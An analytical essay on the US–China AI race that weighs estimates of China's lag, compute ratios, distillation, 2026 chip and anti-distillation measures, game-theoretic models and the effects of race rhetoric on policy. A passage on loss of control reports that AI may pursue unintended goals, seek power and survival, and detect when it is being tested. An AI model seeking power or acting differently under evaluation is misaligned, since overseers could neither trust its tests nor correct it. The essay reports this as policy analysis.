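While advising President Trump on AI, David Sacks said the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts." 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice and covers AI risk, quotes him as an example of the most consequential conclusion people draw from the race framing, namely that a country that pauses will fall behind. Even Amodei, who wants a slowdown, thinks Chinese projects will pull ahead if American companies slow down by more than their lead.

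America would lose its lead by slowing down only if the lead is short and China would keep going at its present speed. There are many estimates of the lead, but far fewer of how much Chinese progress depends on American progress.

### Measuring the lead

A country's lead is usually measured as the time since it passed its rival's present level. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous writer scaling01 calls this the backward-looking gap. The forward-looking gap is how long China will take to reach today's American level. It matters more to a government considering a slowdown, but it is a forecast, so most people quote the backward-looking figure.

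Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many tests of AI models into one score. Since 2023, every top-scoring model has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months.

Much of the disagreement over how far Chinese models lag comes from the choice of tests. According to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*, the Norwegian defence researcher Havard Tveit Ihle found Chinese models four to six months behind on tests with published questions, but eight to ten months behind on tests with secret ones. He thinks Chinese laboratories may be teaching to the test, possibly without meaning to. Estimates for DeepSeek's V4 differ similarly. CFR reports that the company's own paper puts it three to six months behind, while Inc. Russia cites an American government evaluation that put V4 Pro about eight months behind.

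Some low estimates of the gap compare open-weight models with closed ones, not China with the United States. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports one such estimate, 4.4 months, by Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox. Mozilla campaigns for open models. The UK's AI Security Institute did look at Chinese models and found the leading open-weight ones four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV.

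The size of the gap also depends on when it is measured, because companies release models in steps. It shrinks when a good Chinese model comes out and grows again with the next American one. In June 2026, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 matched a Western model from only four months earlier. By late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* warned of a gap of up to nine months, though that is partly a forecast of what will happen if Chinese laboratories lose access to American chips and models.

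Gaps in test scores are even harder to interpret. Bloomberg Intelligence put the best Chinese models about 3% behind on the tests its analysts use, but on the Artificial Analysis index in November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. If both countries' models score close to the maximum on a test, the gap will be small however different the models are.

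All these estimates use released models. A December 2026 article in ChinaTalk adds about two months to the American lead, because OpenAI and Anthropic often hold back their best models for months while Chinese laboratories tend to release theirs quickly. A lead of seven months for released models, and perhaps nine for all models, fits this evidence better than Graylin's two or three months.

### The gap in computing power

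Chinese laboratories are short of chips, so the gap in computing power is a useful guide to how far behind they would be on their own. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much AI computing power as the Chinese ones, counting what those Chinese laboratories rent abroad.

80,000 Hours reports that the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China. The gap in chips in use is much smaller because China gets so many from America. Its companies have bought over a million graphics cards that fall just under the export limits, and smugglers have brought in better chips, in one case by relabelling them with a made-up brand. Most of all, Chinese companies rent chips in foreign data centres. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with their training data on hard drives in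 their suitcases, planning to train a model on about 300 rented servers and fly home with it.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a ratio of only about five. It assumes that the US government keeps enforcing its chip rules poorly, and that China pools almost all its computing power while American companies keep theirs separate. Pooling would matter a great deal for a single very large training run.

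A ratio of 16 does not mean that American models are 16 times better. Each further step in capability requires multiplying computing power, so even large ratios translate into fairly short leads. IFP calculates from past trends that a 16-fold advantage should be worth about 13 months. Since 16 is four doublings, each doubling is worth about three and a quarter months:

lead from compute = 3.25 months × log₂(ratio).

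Under this formula, a fivefold advantage in computing power gives a lead of about seven and a half months, and a 50-fold advantage gives a lead of about 18 months. American laboratories that gave up half their computing power would lose only about three months of their lead.

The formula also raises a puzzle. If computing power alone should put China 13 months behind, why is it only about seven months behind?

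### Fast following

*Fast following* means making progress more cheaply by copying or learning from a leader's published, sold or leaked work. ChinaTalk calls it "drafting", after the way cyclists save energy by riding close behind one another.

Some catching up requires no copying of models. Epoch AI lists gossip between researchers, people changing jobs, and laboratories reconstructing a method from public information. Spies may also steal information that is not for sale. Knowing that something is possible can be enough to persuade others to fund it. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. American laboratories also pay high prices for new training data and practice tasks, which their suppliers often sell more widely and cheaply a few months later.

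Distillation gets most of the attention. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that companies commonly and legitimately use it to make smaller versions of their own models. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission.

Distillation saves so much effort because American laboratories now train their models with reinforcement learning, in which a model searches for the solution to a hard problem by trial and error. According to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, American companies use more than half their computing power on such methods, up from a twentieth in early 2024. A distiller can skip much of the search by training on the successful answers. When DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its most powerful model, the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%.

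Chinese companies seem to be doing this on a large scale. In *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, Wildeford and Bearman report that Anthropic first counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September 2026, Anthropic attributed more than 180 million messages over five months to five Chinese companies. Anthropic is an interested party, and a count of messages doesn't show how much any Chinese model improved.

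IFP estimated, partly from DeepSeek's experiments, that distillation cuts Chinese laboratories' lag by about six and a half months, about as much as quadrupling their supply of chips would. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft similarly thinks the lag could almost double without distillation.

ChinaTalk estimates that China is six to seven months behind now and would be 13 to 14 months behind without fast following. It suspects that losing all forms of fast following would set China back somewhat further, since IFP's figure covers only distillation.

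The estimate may be too neat. Subtracting six and a half months from 13 leaves almost exactly the gap that Epoch observes, so all the other differences between the two countries' laboratories, such as talent and better methods, would have to cancel out. Chan told Congress that distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent and that Chinese laboratories have made genuine innovations. Moonshot says the gains in its Kimi K3 model came from a new architecture. ChinaTalk replies that such innovations also spread to American laboratories, which have more chips for experiments and produce more innovations of their own.

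ByteDance is a rare example of a company giving up distillation. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff in July 2026 that the company would stop distilling other firms' models, and acknowledged that this was causing it to fall behind. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* quotes a Chinese outlet's paraphrase of his reasoning: copying Claude might keep closing the gap, but it would be difficult "to truly surpass" the leaders that way. Another outlet reported that he wanted to avoid trouble with the White House. Whatever his motive, the setback he described supports the view that distillation matters.

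### A test in November 2026

A larger test began in the autumn, when Anthropic and OpenAI started hiding more of their models' reasoning and blocking suspicious accounts. Anthropic says its measures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. On 19 November a US rule took effect that requires many foreign data centres to get a licence before renting large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies.

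The effects appeared quickly. Zhipu had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports that the model was late partly because of the new defences against distillation, and that the chip rule could push it into 2027. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its foreign computing power. Bob Chen, a Shanghai investor, called the combined short-term effect a "total lockdown" in The Korea Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* (2026).

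Chan expects the two measures to work at different speeds. He said in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that blocking distillation mainly affects the later stages of training and so slows updates to existing models. Losing rented chips, he said, does more harm to the huge initial training runs for each new flagship model.

This is fairly good evidence that Chinese progress depends on American models and chips, although the reports about Zhipu and Moonshot rely on anonymous sources. It is too soon to say how large the effect will be. Zhipu released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, the same month and says a new design lets it match models about three or four times its size. If GLM-5.5 and Kimi K4 arrive a year late and still trail by only seven months, distillation and rented chips mattered less than IFP thinks.

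### What if American laboratories slowed down?

ChinaTalk considers two kinds of slowdown. In one, the government restricts what laboratories can use to make progress, such as computing power or AI that automates AI research. According to ChinaTalk, the United States would then lose a chunk of its lead, but probably not all of it.

The formula for computing power gives a rough estimate of how much such limits could shorten the American lead. Suppose American laboratories start with a 16-fold advantage, worth 13 months, and distillation cuts that lead by six and a half months. If the Americans gave up half their computing power, their remaining lead would fall from about six and a half months to about three. If they gave up three-quarters, it would disappear. The US government could offset some of this loss by reducing the computing power available to China, since the lead depends on the ratio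 between the two countries' computing power.

In ChinaTalk's other scenario, laboratories keep developing models at full speed but test them for longer before release. If they hold each model back for another six months, Chinese laboratories have nothing newer to distil during that time, so they slow down too. According to ChinaTalk, the true gap would probably stay the same and might even grow.

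Holding models back has a drawback for security, though. A hospital or a bank cannot use an unreleased model to find flaws in its own software unless the laboratory gives it early access. And the delay protects the lead only if nobody steals the model before its release.

How long would a lead last if American progress slowed and Chinese progress did not? A simple calculation shows why fast following makes such a difference. Let *g* be the number of months by which China trails, and *s* the speed of American progress as a share of its present speed. If China keeps moving at full speed, then

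months until China overtakes = *g* ÷ (1 − *s*).

Chinese laboratories cannot overtake the leader by copying. If copying brings them level with the Americans and they must then rely on their own chips and research, 13 or 14 is a better value of *g* for overtaking than the usual assumption of seven. The table uses seven and 13.5 for illustration.

| American progress | China needs no help from America (*g* = 7) | China can only copy up to the frontier (*g* = 13.5) |
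|---|---|---|
| Stops | 7 months | 13.5 months |
| Half speed | 14 months | 27 months |
| Three-quarters speed | 28 months | 54 months |

American laboratories could work at half speed for a year without falling behind, even on the less favourable assumption. If they stopped completely for a year, Chinese laboratories would draw level on the more favourable assumption and move ahead on the less favourable one. The calculation assumes steady progress, and it would be badly wrong if AI began to speed up its own development in one country but not in the other.

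### Is any lead large enough?

If these estimates are roughly right, the United States could slow down somewhat now and keep its lead. Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, doubts that Washington would ever feel able to. On a trip there, several people told her that America should get further ahead first and could then be more comfortable slowing down. When she asked how far ahead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. She thinks the implicit answer is that a larger lead is always better, so "get ahead first" can justify putting off a slowdown forever.

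According to Qian, people discount the measured lead because they suspect China has some other advantage that will soon show. She examines three supposed advantages in the inputs to AI and thinks none matters much over the course of a slowdown.

Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025, though a few prominent researchers have returned to China. At the end of 2025 DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff, and Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth as much as American ones. But the retention figure covers only researchers who had already moved to America. China trains many scientists, and 80,000 Hours reports that a growing share of the top researchers who study there stay to work, which could matter over a decade even if it hardly matters over a year.

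China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it. Qian also notes that China has less electricity per person, but this matters little because a data centre needs spare power nearby, whatever the national average. She argues more convincingly that power is useless without chips to use it. Cheap electricity helps China run less efficient chips, so this advantage would grow if Huawei could make enough of them.

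Chinese text makes up only about 1.1% of the web, so Chinese and American laboratories mostly train their models on the same, largely Western, text. China's big apps hold much more Chinese text, but their owners block other companies' software and have little reason to share. Raw text is also becoming less important. Qian cites an estimate in which initial training falls from 67% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing power in early 2024 to 7% by late 2026, while later training rises from about 5% to 55%. Later training needs specialised data, which Chinese laboratories still buy from others.

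Qian argues convincingly that these advantages would not suddenly put China ahead during a short slowdown. She is less convincing when she treats the wish for a larger lead as mainly psychological. The gap has varied between four and 14 months on Epoch's index, so a government that cannot be sure of its current lead has a sensible reason to want some margin. But if officials named in advance the lead at which they would accept a slowdown, and the tests they would use to measure it, it would be much easier to tell whether they were being cautious or making an excuse.

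### Why each side might race anyway

A large enough lead lets a country slow down, but whether it will want to depends on what it expects its rival to do and how much it values each outcome. Game theory is the study of such choices. In the tables below, two countries, A and B, each decide whether to hold back or race. The numbers are invented and only rank the outcomes for each country, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). A's number comes first in each cell.

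In a *prisoner's dilemma*, the best outcome for a country is to race alone.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If country B holds back, country A gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. So both race and get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had held back. Trust doesn't help, because a country that was certain its rival would hold back would still race. Only something that changes the payoffs would help, such as an agreement with penalties.

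In an *assurance game*, the best outcome is for both to hold back.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Now A wants to do whatever B does. If each trusts the other, both hold back and neither has a reason to change, but both race if they expect each other to. Suppose A treats the numbers as measures of value and thinks B will hold back with probability *p*. Holding back is then worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*) on average and racing 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so A should hold back if *p* is more than one half. In this game, ways of checking what the other side is doing are very valuable.

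Next suppose that B prefers to hold back whatever A does, perhaps because it wants AI for its factories and has little interest in superintelligence. A's choice then depends only on its own aims. A holds back too if it has the payoffs of the assurance game, since holding back gives it 4 and racing gives it 3, but it races alone if it has the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma.

Evidence that Beijing is not rushing to build AGI gives Washington a reason to slow down if Washington mainly fears being beaten or losing control of AI, but not if it wants dominance for its own sake, because a rival that holds back makes dominance easier to get.

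The tables leave out competition among American companies, which a government may have to restrain even if it has no foreign rival. They also leave out that countries can slow down by degrees and change their minds. A country with a seven-month lead could slow for three months, see whether its rival slows too, and speed up again if it doesn't. Testing a rival this way is one of the best uses for a lead, and it makes misplaced trust much less harmful than the 1 in the tables indicates.

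### The triple risk

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, October 2026) argues that a race to superintelligence would expose the United States to three dangers, which could make joint restraint better than winning.

One risk of racing is that America might lose. At most one side can win, and a race that Washington provoked might end with China ahead.

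Another risk is war. Because AI capabilities are hard to measure, each side could misjudge the other's strength, and both might expect to win. Governments short of time in a crisis might let software make decisions about nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues share Mueller's worry that fear of a rival's AI could lead a country to attack first. They don't think this is likely at present, because leaders tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and both countries have nuclear weapons. They worry more about a crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

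Unlike earlier arms races, an AI race carries the danger that people could lose control of the AI itself. An AI may learn a goal its makers did not intend, and more power and a better chance of survival would help it achieve almost any goal. Testing may not reveal the problem, since current models can often detect when they are being tested. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 40% thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. A race increases the danger because unsafe AI is quicker to build than safe AI and rivals share less of their safety research.

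If Rendall and colleagues are right about the danger of losing control of AI, the two countries are closer to being in an assurance game, because winning alone might be disastrous for the winner too. But governments act on their own view of the payoffs. The paper quotes a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might tolerate a "double-digit risk" of losing control to avoid falling behind. Officials who accepted that risk would still be in a prisoner's dilemma.

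Rendall and colleagues also respond to the proposal to race first and slow down later. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that if America had a healthy lead, it could "cash in" part of it to make superintelligence safe. They object that this assumes China would not attack first, that Beijing would give in to American pressure without unacceptable losses, and that Washington would choose to use its lead for safety. They see little sign that the present administration would make that choice.

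That is a good objection to waiting until superintelligence is close, but a seven-month lead would still help a country that wanted to slow down this year.

### Why a slowdown might still fail

The most serious doubt concerns agentic coding, in which a model writes, runs and corrects software by itself. This is the kind of AI in which China is closest to America. According to ChinaTalk, it is also where Chinese laboratories have gained most from fast following, because American laboratories can hide a model's reasoning but not the code it writes or the tools it uses. Since AI research is mostly software work, a country good at agentic coding could use AI to speed up its research. If America limited that use of AI and China did not, the table's assumption of steady progress would no longer hold, and China could overtake much sooner. Some Chinese researchers doubt this, because automated research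 may need sophisticated infrastructure that laboratories relying on distillation have not built.

Chinese companies might learn to develop models without copying American ones if they had to. ByteDance has accepted weaker models for now in the hope of becoming self-sufficient. The more American companies cut off distillation, the more reason other Chinese companies have to do the same, and if they stopped copying, China would no longer slow down when America did. China's current dependence is therefore a reason to be confident that America would keep its lead if it slowed down in 2027, but not necessarily if it did so in 2030.

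Rendall and colleagues question whether an agreement to restrict superintelligence could be verified and whether governments would accept the monitoring. They also expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on ordinary hardware, in which case counting large data centres would reveal very little. They think joint research on safety might succeed where such agreements fail. No government wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, and during the Cold War the United States gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

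China's progress in making its own chips also limits how long a slowdown could safely last. Huawei's system for linking chips has less than half the capacity of Nvidia's, but Epoch AI finds that Chinese hardware is catching up. Alibaba's chief executive says the company is already training its next models on its own chips. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, told VOA that 2027 will be "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs at close to the performance of leading Western developers. A six-month American slowdown would probably end before these chips could make much difference, but one lasting several years would give China time to replace much of the computing power it now gets from America.

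## Does talk of a race lead to worse policy?

If America leads China by about seven months, its laboratories have time for more safety testing without falling behind. American politicians still cite the race as a reason not to require that testing. Critics blame the race framing for this, and they also say it helps create the race it describes, directs money and attention to the wrong projects, and makes cooperation harder.

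These charges are difficult to test because the two countries are rivals. Governments that distrust each other would probably spend money on AI weapons even if no official had ever said "race". The rivalry could cause both the talk and the policy, in which case changing the vocabulary would not change the policy.

### Telling words from rivalry

To tell whether talk of a race leads to worse policy, researchers need cases where the talk differs but the rivalry is the same. They can create such cases by showing randomly chosen groups of people different messages about China. They can also compare politicians who face the same rival, or check whether lawmakers who heard the race argument acted on it. Private records would be even better evidence, because they might show whether officials believed the argument or only used it to defend decisions they had already made.

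Transformer cites Axios reporters who wrote in January 2025 that every background conversation with President Biden's senior officials "came back to China". Yet Biden issued an order requiring AI companies to report on safety, which President Trump revoked on his first day in office. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said the order had hamstrung American companies without regard to whether China would do the same to its own.

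The two presidents faced the same rival and often used similar language, but they made opposite rules. Believing in a race therefore doesn't force a government to deregulate. More likely, the race gives a government that dislikes regulation a persuasive argument against it.

### Do race messages change people's minds?

In an early experiment, Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, told 2,000 Americans that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. A control group read nothing more. Everyone else read one of three short news articles:

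- A senior national security official said that the United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China.
- Elon Musk warned that the arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war.
- Stephen Hawking appeared in an article with the same warning, and spoke of using AI for the good of all people.

The respondents then rated two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that the United States should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some American advantages.

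Only the Musk article had a clear effect, reducing agreement with military investment by 27%. The official's call to stay ahead of China changed little. On average, people weakly agreed with both statements, and their answers were almost uncorrelated (−0.05). Many of them therefore saw no conflict between investing and cooperating.

This is weak evidence about the race framing, because the control group had also read that an arms race was beginning. The experiment tested whether a patriotic appeal adds anything to the framing, and the appeal seems to add little. The Musk result also needs replication, since the Hawking article warned of the same war without a clear effect. Three articles and two statements gave six chances to find an effect. Even if no article had any effect, six independent tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce at least one false positive about 26% of the time (1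 − 0.95⁶).

Other kinds of message can change what people think about regulation. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) showed 2,142 Americans positive or negative messages about AI's effects on the environment. The positive messages reduced support for regulation and increased support for subsidies. A similar experiment could test the race framing properly by having one group read about a race with China, another read the same facts about Chinese AI without the metaphor, and a third read nothing.

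Polls show what Americans want, but not whether talk of a race made them want it. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72% of 2,000 respondents rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or more out of 10, and 37% gave it a 10. The question did not mention any trade-off. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* asked voters about one in April 2026, and a majority preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead.

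Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats thought it important for the United States to lead in AI. But Change Research found that more Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a seven-country survey, found that support for regulating AI was highest in China, Britain and the United States. If American and Chinese politicians are weakening their rules because of the race, it isn't clear that the public wants them to.

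### Weaker regulation

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their own AI laws for ten years. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) collects supporters' arguments for this moratorium. The head of a technology trade group called it "important in the race against China". A lobbyist said that a fractured, state-by-state system would only slow America down, and advertisements warned against letting China get the upper hand.

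Part of this argument doesn't depend on China, because a company would find 50 different sets of rules expensive even if it had no foreign competitors. Talk of a race adds urgency and makes a complaint about business costs sound like a matter of national security.

The argument failed in Congress, where the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to remove the moratorium from the bill. Jianli Yang, a commentator who takes the rivalry with China seriously, wrote that its removal should not stop Washington from both promoting and regulating AI. In late 2025 Trump instead issued an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Fox News' *Johnson says US will win AI race* describes the order as a moratorium on state AI rules, but a president cannot repeal state laws by himself.

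The race argument's effect on SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, is also uncertain. The bill would have required safety tests for the most powerful models. According to Transformer, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that warned the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The governor vetoed it, but his main stated objection was that it singled out models by size and cost without considering how risky their uses were. A year later he signed a lighter law that makes large developers publish their safety plans.

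Race talk is more directly connected to safety at the Pentagon. Arbel and Tokson quote Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordering his department to put AI into a range of military systems because "speed wins". He added that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", alignment being how well an AI's goals match people's. Someone has to estimate both risks to know which is larger. The existence of a well-armed rival does not show this, though it might make any defence secretary want to hurry.

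#### Abiri's three assumptions

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, gives the fullest argument that weakening safety rules to win the race is a mistake. He calls this policy the "Regulation Sacrifice". He accepts that AI raises real problems of national security and asks whether deregulation solves them. It can do so only if three assumptions hold:

- The extra speed produces a lasting lead.
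- Safety rules slow innovation enough to matter.
- The security that a country gains from its lead is greater than the security it loses through weaker rules.

Abiri rejects the idea that a country can gain a lasting lead in AI, citing a fall in the performance gap between American and Chinese models from 9% to 2% in 13 months. He argues that clear rules can help companies by reducing uncertainty, and that environmental standards helped to create the electric car makers Tesla and BYD. He also thinks deregulation makes a country less safe, for example because fewer checks on orders for synthetic DNA would make it easier for terrorists to produce a biological weapon.

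His evidence against a lasting lead is weak, because a narrow gap in test scores can correspond to a lead of several months. The comparison with cars is also doubtful. Emissions standards gave people a reason to buy electric cars, but requiring companies to test whether their models help with biological weapons does not create an obvious new product.

Abiri's point about security is much better. America's lead over China does not protect Americans if an American model helps someone make a dangerous virus. A rule that prevents this could be worth losing several months of that lead.

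#### What a rule costs

Defenders of the race framing can reply that regulation may reduce a real American lead, though by how much depends on the rule. A law that delayed every new model by three months for testing but left research alone would cut a seven-month lead in released models to four months, where it would stay. A law that slowed research by 10% would reduce the lead by only 1.2 months in the first year, but the loss would recur every year and eliminate the lead in almost six years if China kept going at full speed. Politicians who oppose both kinds of law because of China rarely say how many months of the lead either would remove.

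The comparison also depends on China's own rules. Abiri cites the law professor Angela Huyue Zhang, who thinks Beijing's leniency may give Chinese AI companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones. In July 2023 Beijing dropped a plan to license all generative AI services in advance. But it kept security assessments, algorithm registration and strict political censorship, so Chinese companies face requirements that American ones do not. Abiri suspects the race made Beijing more lenient, though he admits the evidence is circumstantial because Chinese officials make such decisions in private.

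#### The Speaker's answer in September 2026

The race argument returned to Congress after the four largest American laboratories endorsed slowing the development of their models in September 2026, as Phifer (2026) reports in *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said on 13 September that Congress should resist "some sort of emergency moratorium" on AI development. He wanted guardrails, but he also wanted America to keep its edge over China because he thought losing it would threaten national security. Murphy (2026), in *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*, reports that he warned "China will overlap us" if the government starts to regulate.

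Johnson gave other reasons too, saying that the companies disagreed about what the guardrails should be and that Congress knew less about AI than they did. On 29 September, after meeting Trump and industry leaders, he said that consensus in Congress had been "elusive", according to his office's transcript, *Speaker Johnson Addresses Press Following Meeting with President Trump* (2026). The companies had just signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary commitment to internal controls and to internal and external review.

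Congress might therefore have failed to act even if nobody had mentioned China. Both chambers had published principles for AI policy in 2024 without passing a general AI law. The race argument probably made it easier to settle for voluntary promises, since Johnson could present caution about regulation as national defence. This time he used it to oppose what the laboratories were publicly asking for, so critics can't attribute every use of the argument to corporate lobbying.

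### A self-fulfilling race

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh distinguished the dangers of race rhetoric from those of an actual race and of somebody winning it. They argued that the rhetoric could do harm even without a race, by making it harder to discuss openly how AI should be developed. It could also start a race by persuading other countries that they had to hurry.

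Arbel and Tokson explain how this could happen. One government says it is in a race and spends more on AI. A rival cannot tell whether the spending is defensive, so it spends more too, which alarms the first government. Scholars of international relations call this spiral a *security dilemma*.

Something similar happened in the Cold War, when Americans feared a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. By September 1961 American intelligence agencies had concluded that the Soviet Union had no more than about 25 launchers for long-range missiles, so the gap favoured the United States. The United States still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and the Soviet Union later built a huge force of its own. But Soviet leaders had other reasons to build missiles, including their retreat in the Cuban crisis of 1962. Even with the archives open, it's hard to say how much of the build-up resulted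 from the false alarm.

In later work, Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that the story of a US–China race to a decisive strategic advantage is a "dangerous fiction", partly because acting on it could make it come true. With Yi-Ling Lu and two other colleagues, he has traced how technology companies spread the story. Lu's article for Transformer gives the example of Sam Altman, who in 2017 reportedly told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was "just being used as a sales pitch".

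#### What people in China say about American rhetoric

Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the White House published its 2025 plan. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant complained that the plan's opening sentence, on the race to "global dominance", made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is one anonymous remark, but it describes how American words alone could weaken the case for caution in China.

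Chinese officials complain more about American actions than about American rhetoric. In July 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, accused "a certain developed country" of seeking "technological hegemony" and of obstructing other countries' technological development. Abiri quotes this as an example of China's own race rhetoric, but Zhang was speaking nine months after the United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China. If American behaviour has made China more competitive, the chip controls may have contributed much more than any speech.

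The timing also counts against the claim that American rhetoric created the race. Xi told senior officials to occupy the "high ground" in core AI technologies in October 2018, almost seven years before the White House plan. And after years of American warnings about a race to AGI, Beijing still isn't rushing to build it. Those warnings could still become self-fulfilling. One sign would be new Chinese plans that treated AGI as urgent soon after American threats or restrictions, without a technical breakthrough that could explain the change.

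A race can also sustain itself, however people talk about it, when competitors quickly match the leader's advances. OpenAI kept its methods secret when it released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, but DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. Arbel and Tokson therefore think racing ahead often leads competitors to advance too. They acknowledge exceptions such as stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines, where leads have lasted for decades because copying the technology requires factories and practical know-how as well as ideas.

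### Misdirected effort

A government that thinks of AI as a race to the frontier may spend too little on adoption, reliability and safety. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI, as Rendall and colleagues recount. The program would have been very expensive, and it is not clear from the evidence about Beijing's aims that the Chinese government was racing to build AGI.

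But talk of a race can also direct attention to the adoption of AI, which the same commission's *Two Loops* and the White House plan both treat as part of the contest. Officials can learn which part of AI matters most without giving up the word "race".

Europe may be a better example of misdirected spending. *AI Arms Race 2.0*, by the AI Now Institute, a research group that criticises the power of large technology companies, describes a €20 billion European Union initiative to build "gigafactories" with 100,000 AI chips to train models with "hundreds of trillions" of parameters. If national conditions determine most of what a country gains from AI, Europeans might benefit more from spending some of this money on engineers and better records in hospitals and small firms.

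The gigafactories may still be worth building. European governments don't want to depend entirely on American suppliers, which is a reason to build models even if those models come second. After training the models, the same chips can run them for European companies. Whether the money is well spent depends on how much it reduces dependence on American suppliers, and Europe's place in a race is a poor measure of that.

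Private companies provide most of the money for frontier AI. The Pentagon's request for AI spending rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer. But the 2024 request equals about 0.25% of the $725 billion that four American companies planned to invest in 2026.

Talk of a race can influence private investors too. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 for a trillion-dollar expansion of chips and electricity to beat China. Soon afterwards he launched a fund that invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres and now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion. Race talk also takes up officials' time. Matt Sheehan and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment say that "who is winning?" is among the questions officials ask them most often. They answer that AI itself is winning, and that people are nowhere near ready for it.

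#### Another idea of leadership

Arbel and Tokson want the United States to lead by offering the most capable, safest and most reliable AI, but they compare this lead with one in any other competitive industry. Governments weigh the costs and benefits of rules for medicines, cars and power stations, and could do the same for AI. Public money might go to chip design, chipmaking machines, data centres and electricity generation, where an advantage could last longer than in software.

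This alternative is useful because it gives a government that wants to lead a reason to care about safety. A hospital, for example, has little use for a capable model that sometimes invents a patient's test results. But many customers may care more about price. American companies already use Chinese models heavily on OpenRouter, and most buyers cannot easily test a model's safety. To make safety a selling point, a government would probably have to set standards and publish test results, so the strategy depends on some of the regulation that the race argument discourages.

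It also gives a weaker answer to people who mainly worry about war, since a general would still fear an enemy's weapon even if American products were more reliable. Arbel and Tokson reply that a race to build such weapons could provoke a pre-emptive attack. That risk is a reason for arms control, but it does not remove the need for defences.

### Lost cooperation

Critics have warned for years that the race framing would make cooperation on AI safety harder. Paul Triolo's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, published in the Cairo Review, argued that Washington's aggressive approach to China could disrupt progress towards a global framework for AI safety and lead to conflict.

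Transformer gives an example from 2026. After Senator Bernie Sanders called for international cooperation at a Capitol Hill event with two Chinese scientists, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing with top Chinese AI governance officials". Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country but the United States set the global standard. Yet within about a week there were reports that Washington and Beijing were considering official talks on AI, with Bessent leading the American side.

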